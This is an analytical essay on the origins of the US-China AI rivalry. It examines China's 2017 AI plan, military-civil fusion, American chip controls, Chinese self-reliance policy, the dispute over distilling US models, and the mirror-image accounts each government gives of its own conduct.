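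Ding calculated that the 2020 target for the core industry implied tenfold growth in three years, if one commercial estimate of its 2017 size was right. The State Council also planned to have some ethical norms by 2020, the first laws and the ability to assess the safety of AI by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. It acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, had far too few top researchers, and had little international influence over supply chains.

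One of the plan's six groups of tasks covers military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian bodies and the military. The State Council wanted universities, companies and military industry to stay in regular contact and share AI technology in both directions. It wanted civilian researchers to join major defence projects, and the military to use AI in command and decision-making, war-gaming and equipment. Elsewhere in the plan, it wanted AI to detect changes in "group cognition" and public psychology early enough for the authorities to act to maintain social stability.

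These passages are the best support in the text for the American defensive account, but they are short. The military task fills one paragraph of a very long document, much of it about farms, hospitals, traffic and pensions, although national defence also appears in the targets for 2025 and 2030. In a brief written with colleagues, the Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers thought foreign observers had overrated the military goal, which was one among others such as managing the cost of caring for an ageing population. His co-author Elsa Kania was more worried. She expected the Chinese army to use whatever the plan produced to change how wars are fought, though she noted that adapting civilian breakthroughs for military use would not always be simple.

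### American precedents

The Pentagon had built AI into its planning first. In November 2014 it launched the Third Offset Strategy, an attempt to keep its lead over China and Russia with autonomous machines, AI and closer teamwork between soldiers and computers. The name refers to two earlier efforts to offset larger Soviet forces with American technology, through nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons in the 1970s. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, wrote in the preface to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) that American leaders had signalled that AI would play a major part in restoring the country's military dominance. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, including a national research plan that came out nine months before China's.

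The two national plans cover much of the same ground. The American plan has sections on long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethics and law, safety, shared datasets, technical standards and the supply of researchers, and the State Council's plan has tasks under each of these. The American plan set no targets for industry size and no date for leading the world. Ding found evidence that Chinese planners used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point. He suggested that Beijing may have seen AI strategy partly as a contest between two countries, or that the United States may have been able to shape what China did.

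The timing is consistent with American influence but does not prove it. China added AI to its list of large science projects in February 2017, four months after the American research plan appeared, but China's AI plan of May 2016 came before the American one. The kind of influence is also unclear, since officials may copy the layout of a foreign research plan simply because they think it is a good layout. The Third Offset is a more likely cause of alarm, because it was a military programme that Pentagon leaders presented as an answer to Chinese and Russian military modernisation.

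### "A" centre or "the" centre

Part of the disagreement over the plan is about how to translate it. The State Council's goal for 2030, in DigiChina's translation, was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "the" and "a". Siegel thinks "a primary AI center" may be the more measured reading, though she did not settle the question. When the plan came out, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that a vice minister of science called it a step towards making China "a global leader in science and technology".

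CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the aim as making China "the world's leading AI power by 2030". The change from "centre" to "power" matters more than the choice between "a" and "the", because several countries can be centres of innovation but only one can be the leading power. Even with "a", the plan was ambitious, since the State Council also wanted China to reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and applications and to occupy the "commanding heights" of the field. China plainly meant to be in front, but the idea that only one country could be there comes more from the paraphrases than from the plan.

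### Whether the plan was about AGI

A bigger dispute concerns one item in a box of research topics in the 2017 plan. It contains the words *tongyong rengong zhineng*, now the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to match people at most mental work. According to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, China announced in the plan that it intended to create AGI. If so, the Chinese government committed itself to human-level AI years before most politicians had heard of it.

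The analyst Karson Elmgren disagrees. According to Siegel's summary, he asked why such a large national goal would appear in an obscure part of the basic research section, and he read the words as referring to mathematical work on general-purpose models. The item's placement supports him, since it is one of several under "big data intelligence", the first of eight theories. In 2017, DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI" rather than AGI. The word *tongyong* ordinarily describes things with many uses.

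William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reject the distinction. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of how scientists use the term, but weaker evidence of what a drafting committee meant in one line of a list, because officials can use a scientist's technical term as an ordinary adjective.

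Even on Elmgren's reading, the drafters were ambitious. In another passage they hoped for systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". That passage concerns combinations of people and machines, so it is not a plan for an independent AGI, but it is better evidence of large ambitions than the disputed phrase.

Later official uses of the Chinese term for AGI have moved closer to the American sense. China's leadership used the term after a Politburo meeting in 2023, and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, then explained it as "general" AI in contrast to AI built for one task, according to an essay reposted on Personal Learnings. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised to explore development paths for AGI, but the promise took up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document, according to the forum post *China declares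 AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that the term meant general-purpose AI in 2017 but not in 2026, because the new text distinguishes it from general-purpose large models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

Johnson (2025), writing in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, saw clear continuity from 2017 to the present. The later documents do show growing interest, but they show continuity only if the term kept the same meaning, and the 2023 explanation suggests it did not. A reader in 2017 also could not have known what would follow.

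### A command or a wish list

Alarmed Americans treated the plan's targets as forecasts. In November 2017 Schmidt told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030, the three dates in the State Council's plan. According to Siegel, many Americans took the plan as proof that China had long been working towards technological domination. Few had much experience of either China or AI, so they had little basis for checking this impression.

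Specialists who had watched Chinese planning for longer found the plan more familiar. In a brief with colleagues, Creemers compared it to a list for Santa Claus, with little on how to achieve its goals beyond spending money, and thought some phrases were meant to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. In the same brief, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster traced the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology's interest in staying relevant. The ministry was losing influence, and a national AI programme with an office inside it would help. Creemers still warned against dismissing the plan, because officials commit real political capital to such documents and real money follows.

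Ding made the fullest case against the idea that a single national command directed China's AI effort. He argued that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, and that the main immediate motive was economic growth. To estimate China's progress, he built an index of each country's share of the world total in four things AI development needs: hardware, data, research and a commercial sector. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and the two countries would have tied only if data had counted for more than four times as much as each of the other factors. Ding called the index a first cut, and its inputs were rough proxies, but no reasonable adjustment would have put China ahead in early 2018.

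The political scientist Jinghan Zeng explains why a plan of this kind can be both grand and vague. In *Slogan Politics*, as Siegel describes it, a leader announces a slogan or a distant goal and leaves ministries and regional governments to work out the details. They compete with one another, because a province that performs well can win money and favour from the central government. A governor may therefore open an AI park with little thought of the United States.

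### What followed the plan

Local behaviour fits Zeng's description. Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for AI in June 2017, a month before the plan came out. By February 2018, The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) reported signs of implementation at every level of government. Williams writes that local and municipal governments provided two-thirds of China's public spending on science and technology in 2022, and that the city of Hefei runs twelve state-backed venture funds. Even Moutai, a liquor company controlled by Guizhou province, set up funds that invest in chips and biotechnology. Such competition can waste a lot of money, and Ding had warned of boom and bust.

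A government racing for AGI would probably have pooled its country's computing power, because the largest models need enormous amounts of it in one place. Transformer reported that as of 2026 Beijing had made no concerted move to do so. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

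Yet DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched the State Council's hope that some Chinese technologies would lead the world by 2025. Americans who expected China to catch up were closer to the truth than the gap in Ding's index would have suggested, but less right about how it would do so. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that the problem was bans on chip shipments. In 2017, Triolo and Webster predicted that Chinese firms would be among the world's leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but thought private business might deserve the credit rather than the State Council.

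The two readings are therefore less opposed than they look. Disorderly competition among provinces and firms can still produce a formidable rival, and American officials had reason to prepare for one. But the later record undermines the inference that the plan was evidence of a central campaign against the United States, and an account that blames Beijing for starting the rivalry depends on that inference.

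### Two years earlier

Whether China's 2017 AI plan looks like a provocation or a response depends on when a history of the rivalry begins. In a history that opens in July 2017, the State Council declares that China will lead the world in AI and names military uses for it, Americans are alarmed, and the US chip rules follow as a defence. In a history that opens in the summer of 2015, the Pentagon is already organising its strategy around AI. A program from an American company then defeats the Go champion, the White House publishes three reports, and the State Council's plan follows as the answer of a country that admits it is behind.

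Either side can shift the blame again by choosing an earlier starting date. An American advocate can go back a few weeks to Made in China 2025, and a Chinese advocate can go back further, to the launch of the Third Offset in 2014. The American can then point to the Chinese military modernisation that the Third Offset was meant to counter.

A starting date is more convincing when there is evidence that the event caused what came after. Two advisers said that AlphaGo changed officials' minds, though plans were already under way. For the 2017 plan, the evidence is the public reactions of Americans such as Schmidt. Made in China 2025 has a much thinner connection to AI, and the tariffs came too late to have caused the alarm. Starting with the 2017 plan can explain much of what Washington did next, but it means treating the plan as unprovoked, and two people who helped with it said otherwise.

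## The defensive accounts: each side says it is responding to the other

Officials in Washington and Beijing both describe their AI policies as self-defence. American officials say that China set out to overtake the United States, uses civilian AI to serve its army and police, exploited American openness, and would not have returned any restraint that Washington showed. Chinese officials say that the United States wants to keep China down, struck first, and forced China into self-reliance through sanctions. The last claim in each account matters most because it implies that the government had no alternative to competing. If a government had other ways to deal with a real grievance, it chose to compete.

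### China's wish to overtake the United States

Americans most often cite the State Council's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Beijing's military goals are similarly ambitious. *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a defence white paper from the State Council Information Office, commits China to turning its armed forces into "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a commission that advises the US Congress that Beijing meant to catch up with the United States and "ultimately surpass" it, concentrating on technologies such as AI in which the American lead was not secure. Some Chinese scholars said China had already surpassed the United States. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, said in 2017 that it had done so in economic and technological strength. The next year a group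 of Tsinghua graduates petitioned the university to dismiss him, partly because they thought such claims put other countries on their guard.

Wanting to lead in AI is not an act of aggression, and Washington wants to lead too. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Defenders of the American account reply that they are worried about what Beijing would do with a lead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the two governments want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means of getting the power to shape one. They cite Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan, and in the 2019 white paper the Chinese government made "no promise to renounce the use of force" there. American military planners therefore have a serious reason to worry about Chinese AI. But the worry over Taiwan is decades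 older than either country's AI policy, so it is better as an explanation of why Americans are suspicious of Chinese AI plans than as evidence that the plans were hostile.

### Civilian AI, the army and the police

American officials have relied heavily on China's policy of military-civil fusion to make their case. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) recounts that Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo both raised it in speeches, and that the first Trump administration used it to justify banning Huawei from American networks and urging Google and Microsoft to stop working with Chinese partners. The reasoning is that if every Chinese company must share what it has with the army, selling to any of them amounts to selling to the army.

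In their CNAS brief, Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that that picture was wrong in several ways. The policy goes back to Deng Xiaoping's efforts in the early 1980s, and Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy because earlier attempts had stalled. Large state-owned arms makers guarded their monopolies. Private firms that wanted military work struggled with licensing and secrecy rules, and most found civilian customers more profitable. Investment funds for fusion had announced about $68.5 billion, but some appeared not to spend what they raised. No law required companies to take part, although the Communist Party can make a company hand over technology without one. Chinese experts regarded the United States as the country with the most complete fusion, and the Chinese military copied the prize competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

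More recent data favour the American side. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutes. Still, eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The contracts with a published price came to $535.5 million, which is small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year, though the data exclude classified purchases. The study also could not determine whether the fusion policy had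 caused private firms to sell to the military. Civilian AI companies were evidently supplying the Chinese military by 2023, but there is much less evidence that they were doing so on any scale when Pence and Pompeo gave their speeches.

Chinese military writers call the kind of war they expect "intelligentized" (*zhinenghua*), meaning that AI runs through command, weapons and intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* traces the idea through successive white papers. In the 2019 edition, the government wrote that such warfare was "on the horizon". Americans quote that phrase as a statement of intent, but in the next paragraph the drafters admitted that the army had not finished mechanising, lagged "far behind the world's leading militaries" and faced risks from "technology surprise". CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines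 the army's requests for proposals, many of which seek technology to detect American ships and submarines and to counteract American space systems. Others seek software to help with decisions, which the Chinese military sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The buyers plainly have the American navy in mind, but this doesn't show whether China's aims are offensive or defensive, because a country that planned to attack Taiwan and one that feared an American fleet off its coast would both want to find the ships.

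The evidence on policing is stronger. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang, the region where the government has carried out mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app prompted officers to investigate people for things like using too much electricity or driving a car registered to somebody else. Many of the triggers were simple if-then rules, so the system relied far more on police than on AI. But companies such as SenseTime and Megvii were also selling face recognition to Chinese police forces. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put both companies on the Entity List over their role in Xinjiang, along with the camera maker Hikvision.

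Critics of the American account accept that the abuses in Xinjiang happened but ask what they have to do with a threat to the United States. One reply is that a company that helps police Xinjiang has shown it will not refuse the state. That is fair, but Xinjiang is a poor explanation for American policy as a whole. Trump told an interviewer in June 2020 that he had held off on sanctions over Xinjiang because he was in the middle of a trade deal.

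### American openness and technology theft

From the 1980s, American universities admitted many Chinese students, and American companies opened laboratories in China. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and many leading figures in Chinese AI worked there, including Tang Xiaoou, who later co-founded SenseTime. None of this was theft, but people who hold the American version regard it as help that China then used against the United States, and they accuse China of theft as well.

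The best evidence of theft comes from court cases and the security services. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios noted in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to a CNAS commentary (2021), Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military, but the Trump administration produced "scant evidence" of harm when it tried to ban TikTok on similar grounds.

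American prosecutors have weakened their own case by overreaching. The Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018 and ended it in 2022, after several prosecutions of academics collapsed. Some of the theft was real, but the failed cases show how easily officials who expected to find spies mistook unreported Chinese grants for espionage.

### The distillation dispute

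Since 2024 the quarrel over theft has centred on distillation, which is training a model on a rival's outputs. A developer sends a strong model, the teacher, many questions and keeps the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them, then trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's skills cheaply, because the teacher's owner has already paid to develop them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and building 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers warned their colleagues that relying too much on distillation could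 leave China dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The accusations grew more serious over time. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data out of OpenAI's systems, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from their models on a large scale. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory (NSA, 2026).

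The agencies named six companies and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had drawn on eighteen American models to train its Kimi series. They described fake accounts, resellers who strip out customer information, and a grey market of relay services that hide where a request comes from. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for thrift, writing that its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had taken from American models.

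China's commerce ministry responded the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a normal practice that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly over computing power. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Moonshot had already denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

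Both sides are partly right. American firms do learn from Chinese models. Tao (2026), in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, to train its own system. But Alibaba publishes Qwen for others to build on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The NSA, FBI and CISA accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique", as Intelligence Community News reported in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but they object to doing it covertly and without permission. This complaint is awkward for American AI companies, because writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted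 work without asking.

Chinese researchers' own papers show that distillation of American models is common in China, but whether it is the core of Chinese AI is much less certain. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also noted that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can check the traffic logs needed to settle how much distillation contributed.

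The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and according to CyberScoop they described the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell anyone to distil American models.

The evidence for military use comes from an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Members of a Chinese army unit that works on intelligence and cyber warfare wanted help with sensitive source code but could not trust a foreign model with classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and ran that model inside military networks.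 Researchers at a university close to the arms industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media. These cases support American claims about openness and about civilian AI serving the army and the police, although GPT-3.5 was an old model by the time the unit's paper appeared.

The distillation charge doesn't explain how the rivalry began. The agencies trace the campaigns to late 2024, two years after the American chip rules and seven years after the Chinese plan that first caused alarm, so distillation can't have provoked either reaction. The chip rules may even have encouraged it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power because they could get repeated use out of one expensive query.

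### Whether China would have returned restraint

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants limits on AI partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold American companies to a treaty while the Party excuses its own. China is also behind, they say, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements as precedents. They recommend that the United States act alone and hold on to its chokepoints, "denying capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible".

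No Chinese behaviour could count against this argument, because under it a refusal to discuss limits would be evidence of racing and a proposal for limits would be evidence of a trap. The reasoning about the weaker party also applies to the stronger one, because a country that is ahead gains from limits that preserve its lead.

A better test is the agreement Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015 that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The security firm FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had dropped sharply, but that the drop had begun in 2014, before the deal. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was breaking the agreement. By then the two countries were in a tariff war, and neither was inclined to do the other favours. The episode suggests that Beijing will restrain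 itself for a while when it sees a benefit. It gives little support to the view that China never reciprocates, but also little reason to trust that a promise will survive a dispute over another issue.

### What Chinese AI could do when the alarm began

Timing weakens the claim that Washington was responding to a Chinese threat, because the threat was mostly a forecast when the response began in 2017. Chinese companies were among the best at facial recognition, which was useful to the police, but it was Google researchers who published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in June 2017. On Ding's index, published early in 2018, China scored about half as high as the United States. When the Commerce Department announced the chip rules in October 2022, no Chinese company had a chatbot to match ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following month. Baidu unveiled its answer, Ernie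 Bot, in March 2023 with recorded demonstrations, and its share price fell during the presentation.

American officials can fairly reply that they had to look ahead, because chip controls take years to work and would come too late if the government waited for its rival to catch up. Later events supported this argument. Tao cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on a popular ranking in March 2026. Unlike the alarm over the missile gap, this one rested on a forecast that largely came true. But acting against what a rival may be able to do in ten years is prevention, and American officials describe it as a response. Prevention can be wise, but to the targeted country it looks exactly like an attempt to hold it down.

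### The Chinese case that Washington wants to keep China down

Xi stated the Chinese account most strongly in March 2023, when he told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The government had similarly written in the 2019 white paper that the United States had "provoked and intensified competition among major countries" and was pursuing "absolute military superiority".

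Chinese scholars had described this belief well before AI became an issue. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (Brookings, 2012), Wang Jisi of Peking University wrote that Chinese leaders thought Washington's ultimate aim was to preserve its dominance and that it was therefore bound to obstruct a rising China. Wang was reporting their view, and he regretted the distrust it caused.

American officials have supplied some of the best evidence for the Chinese account. In September 2021 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that the United States needed to work with Europe if it really wanted to slow China's rate of innovation. A year later, three weeks before the chip rules, Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that in certain technologies the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Protection against particular weapons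 does not require the largest possible lead. A Chinese diplomat could also cite Dodge and Hochberg's advice to deny China capability as broadly as possible.

The United States also has a long record of curbs on Chinese technology. Kulacki (2025) argues in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that Washington has tried to hold back Chinese science and technology since it imposed sanctions over the Tiananmen killings in 1989. In 2015 the Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing centres that it linked to nuclear weapons work. This stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer.

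Kulacki's "unending series" of restrictions leaves out the rest of the relationship. During the same decades, the United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization, trained its scientists and bought its exports. Trade in goods between the two countries reached a record in 2022, the year of the chip rules. A government bent on keeping China poor would have done none of this. Supporters of the Chinese account reply that Americans were generous while China was far behind and stopped when it began to compete. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits the American one, that Washington changed course because Xi's China had become more repressive and better armed.

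### ZTE and Huawei

Chinese writers most often cite two cases, both involving telecoms companies. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American equipment to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and agreed in the settlement to discipline the staff responsible. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had paid them bonuses and lied about it, so the department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it had halted its main operations.

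Trump then rescued the company, tweeting that too many jobs in China were at risk. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its leadership, and the ban ended in July. The punishment had a sound legal basis, since ZTE had broken the law and then violated its settlement. But by shutting down a large Chinese company and reopening it as a favour to Xi, Trump was treating the case as leverage, and Chinese readers could see that the same could happen to any firm that used American parts.

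The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, after American prosecutors had charged it with bank fraud and breaches of the Iran sanctions. American officials also feared that Beijing could use Huawei's network equipment for spying. Within days Trump said that Huawei might be part of a trade deal, which fits badly with the claim that it was a danger to national security. In 2020 the Commerce Department stopped foreign factories that used American technology from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. The rule affected AI because Huawei had launched its Ascend line of AI chips and relied on TSMC to make them.

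So the claim that the United States struck first is true if it refers to cutting off a major Chinese technology firm. China had not done anything comparable to an American company by 2018. But it had blocked Google, Facebook and Twitter for years, which shut them out of a very large market, and had pressed foreign firms to hand over technology in return for access. Americans who count those actions as the first strike also have a case, although a company can survive losing a market more easily than losing its supply of chips.

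### The hand on the neck

Three days after the ZTE ban, Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, began a series on 35 technologies that China could not make well enough for itself, including lithography machines and chips. The series popularised the term *kabozi*, literally "to seize by the neck" and usually translated into English as "stranglehold". Officials and scientists soon applied it to any import that a foreign government might cut off. The term describes how it feels to be subject to what US officials call chokepoints and regard as assets.

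Xi told China's leading scientists in May 2018 that China could not obtain core technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. In September 2020 Bai Chunli, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the academy would turn the American stranglehold list into its list of research tasks. The 2021 five-year plan made self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development.

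Liu Yadong, the editor of Science and Technology Daily, drew a less convenient conclusion from his own series, that American pressure had exposed a weakness in China without causing it. In a speech in June 2018, he blamed the gap on a lack of scientific spirit at home and complained of people who deceived the country's leaders, the public and themselves by boasting that China had overtaken the West.

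### Self-reliance before the sanctions

Chinese programmes for self-reliance began long before the ZTE ban. In 2006 the State Council published a fifteen-year science and technology plan under the slogan of "indigenous innovation". It aimed to cut China's dependence on foreign technology to under 30 per cent by 2020, and two of its largest projects concerned high-end chips and the equipment to make them. The plan stated that China could not buy true core technology in fields vital to the economy and national security, and Xi used nearly the same words in 2018. In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for bringing the chip industry to the world's advanced level by 2030. That autumn the government set up a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, whose first round raised about 139 billion yuan (some $22 billion). In April 2016 Xi called foreign control of core internet technology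 China's greatest hidden danger.

These dates contradict the simple form of the Chinese claim, because sanctions in 2018 and 2019 cannot have forced a policy that was already twelve years old. The best defence is that the policy responded to earlier embargoes. The United States and its allies had restricted technology sales to China through most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union had withdrawn its engineers in 1960, and the Tiananmen sanctions followed. The 2014 guidelines came a year after Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies exploited American technology. This history gave Chinese planners reason to worry about foreign suppliers. It shows that the policy was a precaution against what others might do, which is also how American officials explain the chip rules.

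The two motives are hard to separate in the case of supercomputers. In 2016, the year after the ban on Intel's chips, China took the top place in the world rankings with Sunway TaihuLight, which was built on Chinese processors. The timing fits the Chinese account well, since the embargo appears to have produced self-reliance, but engineers had been developing the Sunway processors with state money for about a decade before the ban.

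Beijing had already chosen self-reliance before the American sanctions. The sanctions made it more urgent, but they changed the behaviour of companies more than the aims of the state. Before 2018 Chinese firms had little reason to buy an inferior Chinese chip when they could get an American one. Huawei alone spent about $11 billion on American components in 2018. Once any of these firms might lose its supplier overnight, buying Chinese chips became prudent as well as patriotic, which gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. The Big Fund, the state's chip investment fund, also grew, raising about 200 billion yuan in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024.

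### The same facts in two versions

The American and Chinese defensive accounts of the AI rivalry mirror each other, since both draw on nearly the same events. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner saw this pattern in the Cold War and called it a mirror image. In 1960 he travelled around the Soviet Union, talking to people in Russian, and they told him that the Americans were the aggressors, that the American government deceived its people, and that its policy verged on madness. He had heard the same things at home about the Soviet Union.

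| Events | In the American version | In the Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Science plan of 2006, chip fund of 2014 | Early moves to displace American suppliers | Insurance against embargoes China had already suffered |
| ZTE ban of 2018, Huawei listing of 2019 | Penalties for lawbreaking and protection against spying | The opening blows |
| Military-civil fusion | Proof that Chinese companies serve the army | A late attempt to copy the Pentagon |
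| Chip rules of 2022 | A response to Chinese military modernisation | Proof of containment |
| Distillation since 2024 | Proof that China advances by theft | Normal practice, and a use for scarce chips |

In every row, people explain their own side's conduct by its circumstances and the other side's by its character. An American official knows the legal file on ZTE, the interagency arguments and the uses that the rule-writers feared, while a Chinese official knows how inefficient the state arms makers are and how weak the chip industry was in 2014. Neither knows much of this about the other side, so each judges the other by its actions and their effects. In the paper he wrote with Wang, the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal reported that officials in Washington believed China's leaders saw the relationship as a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Wang reported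 that Chinese leaders believed much the same about Washington. This distrust is hard to correct, because anyone who starts from that belief will see a concession as a manoeuvre.

The two accounts mirror each other, but that does not make them equally accurate. The American account has better evidence about China's intentions over Taiwan, its treatment of the Uyghurs, and distillation. The Chinese account has better evidence about which country first used a technological dependency to disable the other's companies, and public statements by Raimondo and Sullivan make its charge of containment hard to dismiss. Both accounts are weakest in claiming that their side had no alternative. China was pursuing self-reliance before the American measures that supposedly forced it to, and the United States acted against a capability that China did not yet have.

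Both sides now describe even moves they have not yet made as responses. In the September advisory, the American agencies suggested that AI companies secretly give altered answers to customers they suspect of distilling their models, which a Chinese developer who received those answers would reasonably call sabotage. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

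## The opportunistic accounts: who gained from the rivalry

Both defensive accounts assume that a government acted because it felt threatened. Opportunistic accounts instead explain the rivalry by who stood to gain, and they make two separate claims. One is that China saw a chance to leap ahead in a young technology, or that the United States used its hold on the chip supply to keep its primacy. The other is that firms, agencies and officials promoted the idea of a Chinese threat because it brought them contracts, budgets or lighter regulation. Either claim can be accepted without the other, since a government may seize an advantage that no lobbyist suggested, and a lobbyist may exaggerate a real threat.

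### States that saw an opening

Chinese leaders have described AI as an opportunity. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that developing AI faster was a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. Chinese planners call the hope behind this "overtaking on the bend", meaning that a latecomer has a better chance of passing the leader when a technology changes direction. They had already applied the idea to cars. Foreign firms were decades ahead in petrol engines, so in 2010 the State Council made electric and other "new energy" vehicles a strategic industry, and subsidies followed. No foreign government was threatening to cut off China's supply of cars. Beijing would therefore probably have sought leadership in AI without any American threat, which weakens its claim that Washington forced it to compete. The comparison also makes the ambition look less hostile,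 since few people regard China's electric car policy as the start of a cold war.

The American version concerns chips. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) describes the aim of American policy as slowing Chinese companies' development of advanced models, and Rhodium Group calls the United States "bent on preserving tech primacy". A chokepoint loses value as the target country learns to do without the supplier, so a government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it early, even if it is not threatened. But opportunity alone cannot explain the timing, because American firms had dominated chip design and much of the equipment market for decades before Washington used that position against Chinese AI as a whole in 2022. According to Transformer, Washington acted then partly because officials had begun to worry about AGI and to believe that the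 first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance.

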